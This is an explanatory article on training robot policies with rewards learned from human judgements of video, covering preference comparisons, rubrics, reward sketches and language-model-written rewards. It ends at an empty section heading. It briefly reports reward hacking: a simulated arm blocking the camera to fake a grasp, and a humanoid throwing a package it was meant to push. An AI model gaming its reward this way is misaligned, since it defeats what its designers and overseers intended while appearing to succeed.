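# Training robots with rewards learned from human judgements of video

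## How a robot learns from a reward

Robots can be trained for tasks that nobody can score with a formula by learning the reward from human judgement. People watch recordings of a robot's attempts and judge them, a neural network learns to predict those judgements, and its output is used as the score that the robot's controller learns to raise. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The method can fail because people misread what the camera shows, because the network's predictions are wrong for behaviour unlike anything in its training data, or because the trial-and-error training enlarges small errors in the score.

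### Observation, action, reward

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a ball from a table. Several times a second, the arm's computer receives an *observation*, which consists of camera images, joint angles and perhaps the forces at the fingertips. It then outputs an *action*, such as a small movement of each joint or a command to close the gripper. The function that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. An *episode*, also called a "rollout" in robotics papers, is one attempt at the task, which ends when the arm lifts the ball or time runs out. A *reward function* assigns a number, the *reward*, to each moment of an episode or to the whole episode.

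Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward becomes large. Most methods count later rewards for less than earlier ones, and the quantity they maximise is the expected discounted total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many episodes, which vary because the ball lies in a different place each time and the policy acts partly at random. Discounting makes a quick grasp score higher than a slow one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward of 1 for lifting the ball counts for about 0.61 after five seconds and 0.37 after ten.

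An untrained arm moves almost aimlessly. Randomness in its actions makes episodes turn out differently, and training works by comparing them. In the simplest algorithms, actions from episodes with above-average total reward become somewhat more likely, and actions from the others become less likely. More elaborate algorithms first estimate how promising each situation is, but they also depend on differences in reward. If every episode earns the same total, the algorithm has no basis for making some actions more likely than others.

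### Rewarding success or rewarding progress

The obvious reward for the ball task is 1 if the arm lifts the ball and 0 otherwise, but this reward is hard to learn from. Suppose the untrained arm lifts the ball by luck once in a thousand episodes. There is then about a 97% chance that thirty episodes contain no success, and an episode in which the gripper brushed the ball gets the same 0 as one in which it hit the table. When the arm does succeed, it gets a single reward after perhaps a hundred actions, with no sign of which actions mattered. Working out which ones did is the problem of credit assignment, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, single out tasks whose only informative reward comes at the end as particularly hard.

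A *progress reward* rises as the task nears completion. The robot gets some reward for reaching towards the ball, more for touching it, and more again for closing its fingers round it. But a progress reward can encourage stalling. Suppose the arm received 0.9 at every step for keeping its gripper near the ball, and a single 1 for a lift that ended the episode. Hovering for a hundred steps would bring a discounted total of about 57, while lifting the ball at once would bring 1. One remedy is to reward only advances. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far along the robot is by matching its last few video frames to a recording of one successful attempt, and gives a reward only when that estimate passes its previous maximum.

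They also compared the two kinds of reward on a real two-armed robot. They began with π0, a ready-made policy that had learned from demonstrations, and gave it thirty practice attempts per task. In thirty test attempts afterwards, the policy with a success-only reward picked up an eraser 9 times, opened a drawer 16 times and passed an object from one hand to the other 5 times. With the progress reward the counts were 17, 19 and 14. Thirty tests are few, and the drawer result alone could easily be chance, but the progress reward also stayed ahead on all three tasks after sixty and ninety practice attempts. (The progress estimate here comes from comparing videos, without human ratings. The advantage of frequent reward over rare reward does not depend on where the reward comes from.)

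How much this matters depends on how often the policy succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar contrast outside robotics, in training video-generating models to solve puzzles. A success-only reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often, but it gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles with an initial success rate near zero. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) includes a test of an intermediate reward, in which a large pretrained model watched a simulated arm try to open a microwave and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Policies trained on that score did better than those trained on success alone, but worse than those given a reward at every step.

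Progress rewards can give partial credit to attempts that were never going to work. When Yang and colleagues compared one failed and one successful attempt at folding a cloth, four existing progress models gave the failure 82% to 97% as much reward as the success, and even their own model gave it half as much.

### From judgements to a policy

For the ball, an engineer might manage to write a decent progress reward by hand. For folding cloth, or for grasping a ball *gently*, it is much harder, and this is where human judgement comes in. In outline the process runs as follows:

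1. The arm attempts the grasp many times under its current policy while a camera records the episodes.
2. People watch some of the recordings and judge them, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts.
3. Engineers fit a *reward network* to the judgements, so that it gives higher scores to the attempts that people preferred.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the network's output as the reward.
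5. The changed policy makes new attempts, people judge some of those, and the cycle repeats.

The network saves labour. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that having a person supply every reward over that time would take far too much work.

The process has to be repeated because early recordings show only some of what the network must learn to judge. If they show an arm flailing near a ball, the network can learn from people's judgements that being closer to the ball is better, but not that a firm grip is better than a loose one, because no recording contains a grip. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Active Reward Learning* that the policy and the model of the reward have to develop together, each supplying what the other lacks.

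Daniel and colleagues trained a real robot hand with five fingers and fifteen joints to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials, and an expert rated a small number of them on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. A statistical model predicted the ratings of the remaining attempts and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. The expert gave a new rating only where that uncertainty was high. The first trial took six ratings and the second twelve. The third took 27 because a thumb joint failed partway through and the hand had to find a different grasp. All three trials ended in successful grasps. They also tried a simple hand-written reward based on reaching a certain total force across the fingers. With this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box but not to keep it the right way up, which the expert's ratings had taken into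 account.

In that experiment, the expert watched the robot itself repeat an attempt, not a video, and the reward model used fingertip forces instead of images. One advantage was that the same model later trained the hand to grasp a wooden pestle without any further ratings.

New judgements also help to correct the reward network. Stanford's lecture *Learning Rewards* describes the danger of training such a network only once. The learning algorithm steers the robot towards whatever the network scores highly, which may include situations that were not in the network's training data.

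*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. In one simulation, for example, a robot arm was rewarded for how its grasp looked on camera, and it held its gripper between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

### Copying a demonstration, or inferring a reward from it

Two older methods avoid a hand-written reward, and both start with a person doing the task. In *imitation learning*, the person steers the arm to the ball a few dozen times, and the policy learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. It needs no reward. But when a small error puts the gripper somewhere that no demonstration passed through, the policy responds poorly and the errors compound. Practice can correct some of this. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that Stanford presents, a robot that only copied fifty demonstrations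 succeeded 26% of the time. A robot that started from the same demonstrations and then practised by reinforcement learning succeeded 62% of the time. Its reward came from a network that had learned to recognise the demonstrations' final states.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a demonstration to work out what the person was trying to achieve. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a common version. The engineer chooses measurable features of a situation, written $\phi(s)$; for the ball, these might be the distance from gripper to ball, the grip force and the ball's height. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = \langle w, \phi(s) \rangle$. The algorithm finds the best policy under the current weights $w$, changes the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than that policy, and repeats both steps. Because the result is a reward, the robot can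 use it to practise in situations that the person never showed.

A good demonstration, where one exists, helps a lot. Akrour and colleagues compared inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from a demonstration, with a method that learned only from rankings of the program's own attempts. The demonstration led to the best policy by the second round on a simulated drug-dosing problem, and by the seventh on a simulated car that had to climb a hill, on average. The rankings took about fifteen rounds in both cases. However, each ranking gave only one bit of information, whether an attempt was better than the best so far, while inverse reinforcement learning had a complete expert performance from the start. Daniel and colleagues found a smaller difference between demonstrations and ratings in a simulated task where a movement had to pass through set points. After five demonstrations or five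 ratings, the ratings gave the better result when there was one point, and the demonstrations did when there were two. After twenty, the ratings were slightly ahead on both.

The case for judgements rests mostly on tasks where demonstrations are poor or impossible to get. A person can use a joystick to close a two-fingered gripper round a ball, but Knox and Stone note that many robots have too many moving parts for any simple set of controls. Christiano and colleagues add robots whose shape is nothing like a human's. Someone who wants to demonstrate helicopter flight must first learn to fly, and a fast movement such as a basketball throw is hard to show by guiding a robot's arm. Swarms of small robots are harder still because the goal describes what the whole group does, so the designer has no reward to write for a single robot and no obvious way to act out its part.

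In all these cases, a person may still recognise a good attempt when they see one. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders ways of teaching a robot by the expertise they require, from most to least: assigning a reward to every possible situation, demonstrating the task, correcting the robot's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

### The work before 2017

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the first system in this line, a trainer watched a program play Tetris live, rather than in recordings, and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval; by its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. It did not add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer was assumed to take a move's consequences into account already. Other researchers replaced ratings with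 comparisons. In a method that Akrour and colleagues introduced in 2011, an expert ranks each complete new attempt against the best one so far; their 2012 version chose the attempts so that fewer rankings were needed. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used pairs of short snippets that began from the same situation. Both 2012 studies used a program in place of the human judge. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a person may choose wrongly when two attempts are close in quality. In simulation, they found that when the system's estimate of its user's competence was too low, it learned more slowly and offered less useful comparisons, which led the simulated user to make more mistakes. The small humanoid robot Nao needed 10 comparisons to reach a target pose in a simple version of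 the task and 24 in a harder one. Daniel and colleagues returned to numerical ratings that same year, arguing that a comparison cannot express how much better one attempt is, and tested the idea on the grasping hand. All these systems learned small problems or relied on compact descriptions of behaviour, such as a few measured forces or the share of time spent in each kind of situation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long.

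## Why people's judgements can replace a hand-written reward

Someone watching a robot scramble an egg can see whether it is going well, but would struggle to write a formula that scores it. Christiano and colleagues, who use this example, point out that the formula would also have to work from the robot's sensors. It would have to turn camera pixels and joint angles into a number for how well the egg is cooked and how much of it is still in the pan. Writing a reward by hand therefore requires choosing the quantities that make up good behaviour and finding a way to measure them.

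The first problem is that a hand-written reward can favour the wrong behaviour, even when every measurement is available. Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together, and rewards it for moving forward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the robot may earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. The engineer can add terms for leg timing, posture and smoothness, but each term needs a weight, and badly chosen weights can spoil the gait again. A person who sees two videos can pick the better trot without choosing any terms or weights.

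The second problem mostly affects real robots. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a reward for bringing the gripper close to a ball takes one line of code. A real arm has camera images, and someone must first build a vision system that finds the ball in them. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) says that hand-written rewards have worked on real robots for simple behaviours, such as grasping or flying without crashing, but scale poorly to more complex tasks. A reward network can take the camera images as input, so nobody has to write a program that locates the ball.

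### The simulated backflip

The Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg. It has a torso, a thigh, a shin and a foot, with a motor at each of the three joints, and it moves only in a vertical plane. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code of a reward that the company's researchers wrote to make the Hopper do backflips. As a formula, the reward at each step is:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

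OpenAI published the code without explaining it, but the variable names and the Hopper's standard list of measurements show what the terms are:

- $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second. It is negative when the torso rotates forwards.
- $h$ is the height of the torso in metres, so rotating in the air earns more than rotating near the ground.
- $p$ multiplies each motor's command by the speed of its joint and adds up the three results. It is large when the motors drive the joints hard in the direction they are already moving, as in a push-off.
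- $v$ is the speed at which the robot travels backwards. Its weight is the smallest of the three.

Because $\omega$ multiplies everything else, a high jump without rotation earns nothing, and a forward somersault normally loses reward. With $p$ and $v$ at zero, rotating backwards at 5 radians per second earns 7.25 when the torso is 1.5 metres up and 5.75 when it is half a metre up. The motor term can add much more than height does. If all three motors are at full command and the joints are turning at 5 radians per second, it adds 1.5 inside the bracket, while a height of 1.5 metres adds 0.45. No term rewards a complete turn or a landing. A good landing increases the reward only indirectly, because a robot that has fallen over cannot easily keep rotating.

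Writing a reward for backflips by hand took two hours. To train a policy from human judgements instead, a person compared about 900 pairs of short clips in less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. According to Christiano and colleagues, the resulting policy consistently flips, lands upright and flips again. OpenAI calls the backflips produced by the hand-written reward "a lot less elegant".

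Christiano and colleagues reached that verdict themselves. They also gave the feedback for the backflip, and they did not ask outsiders to compare the two results. A backflip has no standard score, so the evidence for its quality is the video. Another engineer might have written the formula in less than two hours or added a term for landing. The experiment also provides little evidence about measurement, because people watched video but the reward network used the same kind of exact simulator readings as the formula. It does show that a person can convey a fairly complicated movement without deciding how to weight height against rotation. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg this way, using 800 comparisons and again taking less than an hour.

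### Where judges beat the written reward

Human judgements can be compared more strictly with a written reward on tasks that already have one. Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, hid the written reward from the learning program, and used it only to score the final behaviour. They also ran the same method with a program in place of the human judge. This program always preferred the clip with the higher written reward, so any difference between the results with the program and with human judges came from the answers they gave.

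On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the written reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than the program's, and at worst people had to give about twice as many to get the same result. On two tasks, however, the human answers worked better.

In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot has to move to the right. Christiano and colleagues told the judges to prefer a clip in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Policies trained on these judgements clearly outperformed those trained on the program's answers, even when scored by the written reward. That reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the judges' preference did.

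The other was Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. A program that starts by steering at random seldom overtakes anything, so the score gives it little to learn from. The judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, such as closing in on the car ahead. The program trained on their answers scored higher than the same kind of learning algorithm trained on the game's own reward. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes the final performance as superhuman. The researchers also used about 1,300 comparisons to train a policy for a different goal, staying level with other cars, for which the game's score would have been the wrong reward.

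In both cases people supplied a better progress reward than the one in the task. An engineer who knew about the problem could have given Enduro a reward for closing the gap to the next car, so the human judgements beat those particular formulas, not the best formula anyone could write. Each human result also comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. On most of the Atari games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the program's answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are hard to follow in that game. DeepMind also counts Breakout as a failure.

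### What people still specify

Somebody had to write the sentence in the instructions that gave the Ant its advantage. For the Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, Christiano and colleagues told judges that staying at a middling distance throughout a clip was better than being close for part of it and far away for the rest. That is a rule in plain English for adding up reward over time. Instructions like these are still easier to write than a formula, because "standing upright" doesn't have to specify the angle at which upright begins. But if the instructions prioritise the wrong thing, the reward network will learn that priority, however carefully people judge.

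On a real robot there are more choices to make. Cabi and colleagues had people draw *reward sketches*, curves that show how close the robot is to its goal at each moment of a video. The people did not have to write a reward formula, but the engineers still fixed a good deal around them:

| What people choose | An example |
|---|---|
| Instructions to judges | Christiano and colleagues put standing upright before speed for the Ant. |
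| Success threshold | On a scale from 0 to 1, Cabi and colleagues counted a moment as successful if its sketch was above 0.85. |
| Cameras | The same team put three cameras around the robot's cage and three on its wrist, then chose which views each network received. |
| Safety limits | They kept the gripper inside a space of 35 by 35 by 15 centimetres and limited how far it could turn. |
| End of an episode | Their episodes lasted 20 seconds, or less if the robot had to stop for safety. |

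The rule for ending an episode can reveal part of the task. Many simulated robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over. The robot then earns no more reward, so it can learn to stay on its feet from this rule alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed such rules from their experiments, so that human feedback would be the only guidance. The standard rule for the Hopper would also have made the backflip impossible, because it ends the episode as soon as the torso tilts too far.

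They also removed a penalty for using large motor forces, since a judge cannot see forces in a video. On a real machine, large forces can wear out the motors, and a written penalty on them is simple to compute. A formula therefore handles motor forces better than human judgement does, and an engineer can add such a penalty to a reward learned from people.

### Grasping with an engineered reward

Some tasks hardly need human judgement. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to pick objects out of a bin. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, with 0.05 deducted for every step before the end. Seven real arms collected over 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts on objects not used in training.

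The robots checked whether a grasp had succeeded by comparing two pictures of the bin, without locating any object. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The arm then opened its gripper over the bin, and the camera took another picture. If the gripper had been holding an object, that object would now be in the bin and the pictures would differ. A program subtracted one picture from the other and recorded a success when the difference was above a threshold. Dropping the object also put it back for the next attempt.

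The subtraction test made mistakes, particularly with small objects that changed few pixels. Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 recorded failures of the final policy and found that 3 were actually successes. Checking only recorded failures could not reveal the opposite error, an empty gripper recorded as a success. The policy learned well despite the errors. At three to five seconds per judgement, the usual pace of the judges in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, labelling every grasp by hand would have taken about 480 to 800 hours. A reward network would need labels for only a fraction of the grasps, but the subtraction test needed none.

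Even so, the reward took some engineering. In one comparison, a policy trained without the deduction for time succeeded in 53% of its grasps, and one trained with it succeeded in 63%. Discounting later rewards more steeply to hurry the robot lowered success to 28%. The engineers also let the policy decide when to end the episode instead of using a scripted rule, which raised success from 81% to 87% when they trained only on stored data. Their safety limits kept the robot from reaching some objects in the corners of the bin.

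Grasping suits this approach because success visibly changes the bin and the manner of the grasp does not matter. If the task were to pick up a ripe tomato *gently*, the before and after pictures might differ just as much when the robot crushed it. Many other real-robot tasks have no such test. In *RoboReward* (2026), a person marks each success, and these marks are the standard for judging automatic rewards.

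### Language models that write the reward

Engineers usually write rewards by trial and error. In a survey that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) cite in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said that they worked this way, and 89% said that the rewards they ended up with were not as good as they could be. Eureka hands the trial and error to a language model, in this case GPT-4:

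1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that list the available measurements. It writes 16 candidate rewards as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each candidate.
3. A *fitness function*, which people have supplied, scores how well each policy does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

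After five rounds, a search has tried 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' expert designers on 24 of them. On a selection of tasks, they also had Eureka start from the expert's reward, and the result was better than either the expert's reward or the one Eureka produced without it. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits the experience with the Hopper's weights.

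So a language model can take over much of the work of choosing terms and weights, but it is harder for it to supply the measurements they depend on. Eureka's code for turning an object in a robot hand uses the object's exact orientation and the exact positions of the fingertips, which the simulator provides. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real robot often has no access to the true positions of objects, and that practising as much as these methods require would cause wear and danger. Eighty training runs are practical in a fast simulator, but rarely on real arms.

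Engineers can avoid this by training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a real robot, since a finished policy no longer needs a reward. This requires a simulation that is close enough to reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a reward that Eureka found only in simulation, with no random variation in the simulated physics and no instruction about safety. A real four-legged robot running the resulting policy had a speed of 0.0 metres per second. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that DrEureka, a later version in which the language model also chooses how much to vary the simulated physics, produced policies that worked on real legged robots without further training.

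Eureka also depends on its fitness function, and a policy can score well on that while behaving badly. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, keeping contact with it and pushing it to a goal. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the goal instead. Their own system adds a model that describes what went wrong in videos of the trained policy. When the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso, the system changed the reward code so that forward movement earned reward only while both hands were touching the package.

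Across four humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.70 for following instructions, and Eureka scored 0.47. But Eureka completed the tasks more often, 52% of the time against 42%. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave the instruction scores, so they show agreement between models, not necessarily with people.

Sadikoglu and colleagues had reason to be careful about scores from video models. Their system, ROOT, also revises reward code after a model has watched the robot. A panel of three video models rated simulated trots and gave one rival method's policy 3.94 out of 5, but the same policy scored 0% on a measure that combined survival, speed, leg timing and smoothness. The researchers therefore also asked people, who preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of five rival methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The lower figure is close to chance. One of ROOT's trotting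 policies, trained in simulation, also kept its diagonal rhythm on a real four-legged robot.

Ma and colleagues had already used human judgement in one Eureka experiment. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of the 20 people who compared the new runner with Eureka's original preferred the new one, although it was slightly slower. The person did not have to know the simulator's variables, and GPT-4 could make the revision without a fitness function.

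Reward code can also run on real robots if something else supplies the measurements. Xu and colleagues track points on the gripper, the object and the target in camera images, and a language model writes a reward that is calculated from the positions of these points. Five demonstrations were enough to fit the reward for each of three tasks on a real arm, including unscrewing a light bulb. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also has a model write reward code that uses points in the scene, but rebuilds the scene in a simulator for training.

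In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote success tests for real robots. For inserting a pin into a hole, the test combines the camera's view of the alignment with the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. For threading a cable tie, the test checks from two camera angles whether the strap has gone through the head, because a single view could be misleading. Using such tests as the reward, the agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as sorting pins into a box, when the robot was allowed up to eight tries. None of this required simulator state, but it did require a few minutes of recordings in which people showed the agents successes and failures. The agents adjusted the tests until they agreed with those examples.

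## How people judge recorded robot attempts

The simplest way to judge a recorded attempt is to mark whether it succeeded. A person watches the whole episode and enters 1 if the robot completed the task it was given and 0 if it did not. In one test in *RoboReward*, a real robot arm practised putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer, with these marks as its only reward. The arm practised each task for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so the person had to mark at least 86 episodes per task.

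It is easy to judge whether a drawer is open, but harder to define success for a task with several requirements, such as laying a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, note that the reward becomes too rare if judges accept only perfect results, but that accepting imperfect ones rewards their faults. In their experiments, policies trained on success marks learned to put everything in the right place but often dropped the plates.

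A single mark also doesn't show what happened during the attempt. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that fumbles, tries again and succeeds gets the same mark as one that succeeds on the first try.

### Grades on a rubric

A grade can give credit for partial success. RoboReward's rubric has five levels, each describing the scene at the end of the episode. The last column gives illustrative examples for the instruction "put the mug upright in the sink".

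| Grade | Final state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no success | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed. | The mug is where it started. |
| 2, minimal progress | There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough. | The mug is slightly closer to the sink. |
| 3, partial completion | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet. | The mug is standing beside the sink. |
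| 4, near completion | The place and intent are right, but one minor requirement is unmet. | The mug is in the sink, on its side. |
| 5, perfect completion | Every requirement is met. | The mug is upright in the sink. |

The RoboReward team chose a five-level reward because people can apply five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. In a simulated test, policies learned about as quickly from the five-level reward as from a continuous progress score, and faster than from a learned success mark. A program assigned the grades in this test, so it did not measure how consistently people use the five levels. The rubric covers only the final state, so a robot that bumps a glass on its way to the sink could still earn a 5.

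People sometimes check a grade instead of choosing one. For most of RoboReward's 2,831 test examples, software assigned a grade, and a person watched the video and confirmed that the grade was justified. The team discarded examples that failed this check. Confirming a grade is probably quicker than choosing one, but a person may accept a proposed 4 when they would have chosen 3 on their own.

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes RoboArena, a shared programme for testing robot policies that collects several kinds of judgement. An evaluator writes an instruction, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator, who doesn't know which policy is which, scores each attempt from 0 to 100, picks the better of two, and writes a short reason, such as an unstable grasp or an unsafe contact.

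### Comparing two recordings

In a pairwise comparison, a person decides which of two attempts is better without having to score either. Judges for Christiano and colleagues watched two short clips and chose one of four answers: the left is better, the right is better, they are equally good, or it is impossible to tell. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers left out pairs that the judge could not compare. The two clips usually began in different situations, so the researchers told judges to consider only what they could see happening in the clip. Judges of the Atari games first played each game for five minutes, because a short clip often does not show what the player is trying to do.

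People took three to five seconds on average to answer a question about these one- to two-second clips. A task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or 30 minutes to 5 hours of work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment.

The researchers also looked at how long clips should be. The reward network learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. Single frames worked poorly on the simulated robots, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Very short clips saved little time, because a judge needs a moment to work out what is going on. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length, so the researchers used about the shortest length for which this was true.

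Comparing complete episodes takes about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing clips, by one estimate, but it lets the judge see consequences, such as a poor grasp that leads to a drop ten seconds later. Torne and colleagues add that two clips from a long task may show different stages of it, so a judge may have to decide whether a good first fold in a pair of shorts is better than a mediocre third one, which is hard to say.

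### Asking about the manner of an attempt

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 comparisons of complete episodes to build a reward for a humanoid robot. The tasks were packing an object into a box, putting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert judged every pair, watching video of the two episodes side by side from two cameras on the robot's head and one outside it. The expert chose the attempt that did the task better and had cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts.

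So few comparisons were enough because they were needed only to choose among scores that the language model GPT-5.5 had already produced. For each episode, GPT-5.5 wrote 12 different sequences of scores, using a scoring guide and a list of outright failures for the task. A program then picked one sequence per episode so that the total scores agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. The comparisons limit this selection only loosely, because the 100 pairs contain about 200 episodes. Most episodes appear in only one pair, and any of 144 combinations of sequences might put that pair in the right order. Much of the detail in the reward therefore comes from GPT-5.5 and the scoring guide.

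The expert also had to combine four qualities into one answer, and these can conflict. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Judges could reasonably disagree about which attempt is better overall, and a single answer would not show why.

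To address this, the researchers ask a judge to watch two complete episodes side by side and, for each criterion separately, pick the better one or mark them as equal. For the toast task, judges typed in their own criteria and came up with 41 labels. The researchers trained the policy on five criteria: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and plating quality. They fixed the criteria in advance for the other three real-robot tasks, which were laying the table, folding shorts and putting a cube in a bowl.

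The toast judges compared 295 pairs and gave more than 1,477 answers, about five per pair. Judges gave answers on separate criteria about 1.85 times as fast as overall comparisons, because they could give several after watching the videos once. But at five answers per pair, judging each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as making a single overall comparison.

To check whether the benefit came only from having more answers, Torne and colleagues also collected 1,492 overall comparisons for the toast task. The policy trained on these succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, while the one trained on separate criteria succeeded in 14. Some of the difference may come from how the policies used the scores, since the first received a single total and the second received a separate score for each criterion.

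Judges' attention also shifted as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, many of their answers were about whether the robot had made each fold at all. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment.

### Drawing progress along a video

In the interface that Cabi and colleagues built, a person makes a reward sketch by drawing a curve between 0 and 1 while moving through the video. The screen shows the frame at the cursor. If the task is to stack a green block on a red one, the curve might rise as the gripper closes on the green block, fall if the block slips, and enter a green band at the top once the block is on the red one.

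One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. At 300 frames a minute, sketching a full 200-frame episode would take 40 seconds. People sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, and 585 for lifting a cloth, which at that speed would take about 10, 13 and 6.5 hours. The sketched episodes were only 2% to 3% of the recordings available for each task, and the reward network scored the rest.

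Any two frames in an episode can be ranked by the height of the sketched curve, so a sketch of 200 frames gives 19,900 comparisons. Pairs of neighbouring frames add little because they look almost the same.

The format works only when a person can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for tasks where variable speed matters, or for cyclic motion such as walking. A walking robot's legs keep returning to the same positions, so no point in the stride is closer to the goal than another. People can still compare two short clips of walking, as they did with Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots.

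Zhai and colleagues ask for fewer marks but more information about each. An annotator reads the instruction, writes a plan with milestones, and then marks the moments when something changes, such as a completed step, a failed grasp or a recovery. Each mark has a value from −100 to 100. Zero is the starting state, and a negative value means the robot has made matters worse, for instance by moving the wrong object. The annotator also describes the scene and the robot's action, explains the value, says what went right or wrong, and suggests a correction. The collection has 464,446 marks on 35,230 videos, or about 13 per video. Some videos show the same episode from different cameras.

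A model trained on these annotations divides new episodes into segments of progress, idling, movements that lead to failure, and recovery, so people do not have to divide each episode by hand. Only the progress and recovery segments go into the policy's training data. If an arm drops a test tube and picks it up again, the policy can learn from the approach and the recovery without copying the drop.

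Zhai and colleagues also use judgements that people make live. Two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots and presses a key when one needs help, and the other takes control of it remotely. Each key press also serves as a label for a second model, which learns to predict when a robot needs a person to take over.

### How consistent the judgements are

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. The difference was most noticeable on the simulated robots and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They reported this from experience and gave no rate of agreement between judges.

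The researchers measured a related effect using a program as the judge. On the robot tasks, reward networks trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than networks trained on the exact reward total for each clip. The likely cause is that the totals varied greatly in size, which made them hard for a network to predict. Human inconsistency cannot explain the difference, since the program made no mistakes. On the Atari games, where the researchers limited the size of the rewards, neither comparisons nor totals were consistently better.

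In reward sketches, too, Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better but often used different scales. One person might draw a successful grasp at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The researchers therefore trained the reward network on the order of frames within each episode and on whether each frame counted as a success, rather than on the exact height of the curve. Tian and colleagues likewise used RoboArena's scores only to rank attempts at the same task.

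Relying on order doesn't show how much better one attempt is than another, as Daniel and colleagues had pointed out in defence of ratings. A judge can give the same answer when the improvement is barely noticeable as when one attempt is a clean grasp and the other breaks a glass.

### Choosing which recordings to judge

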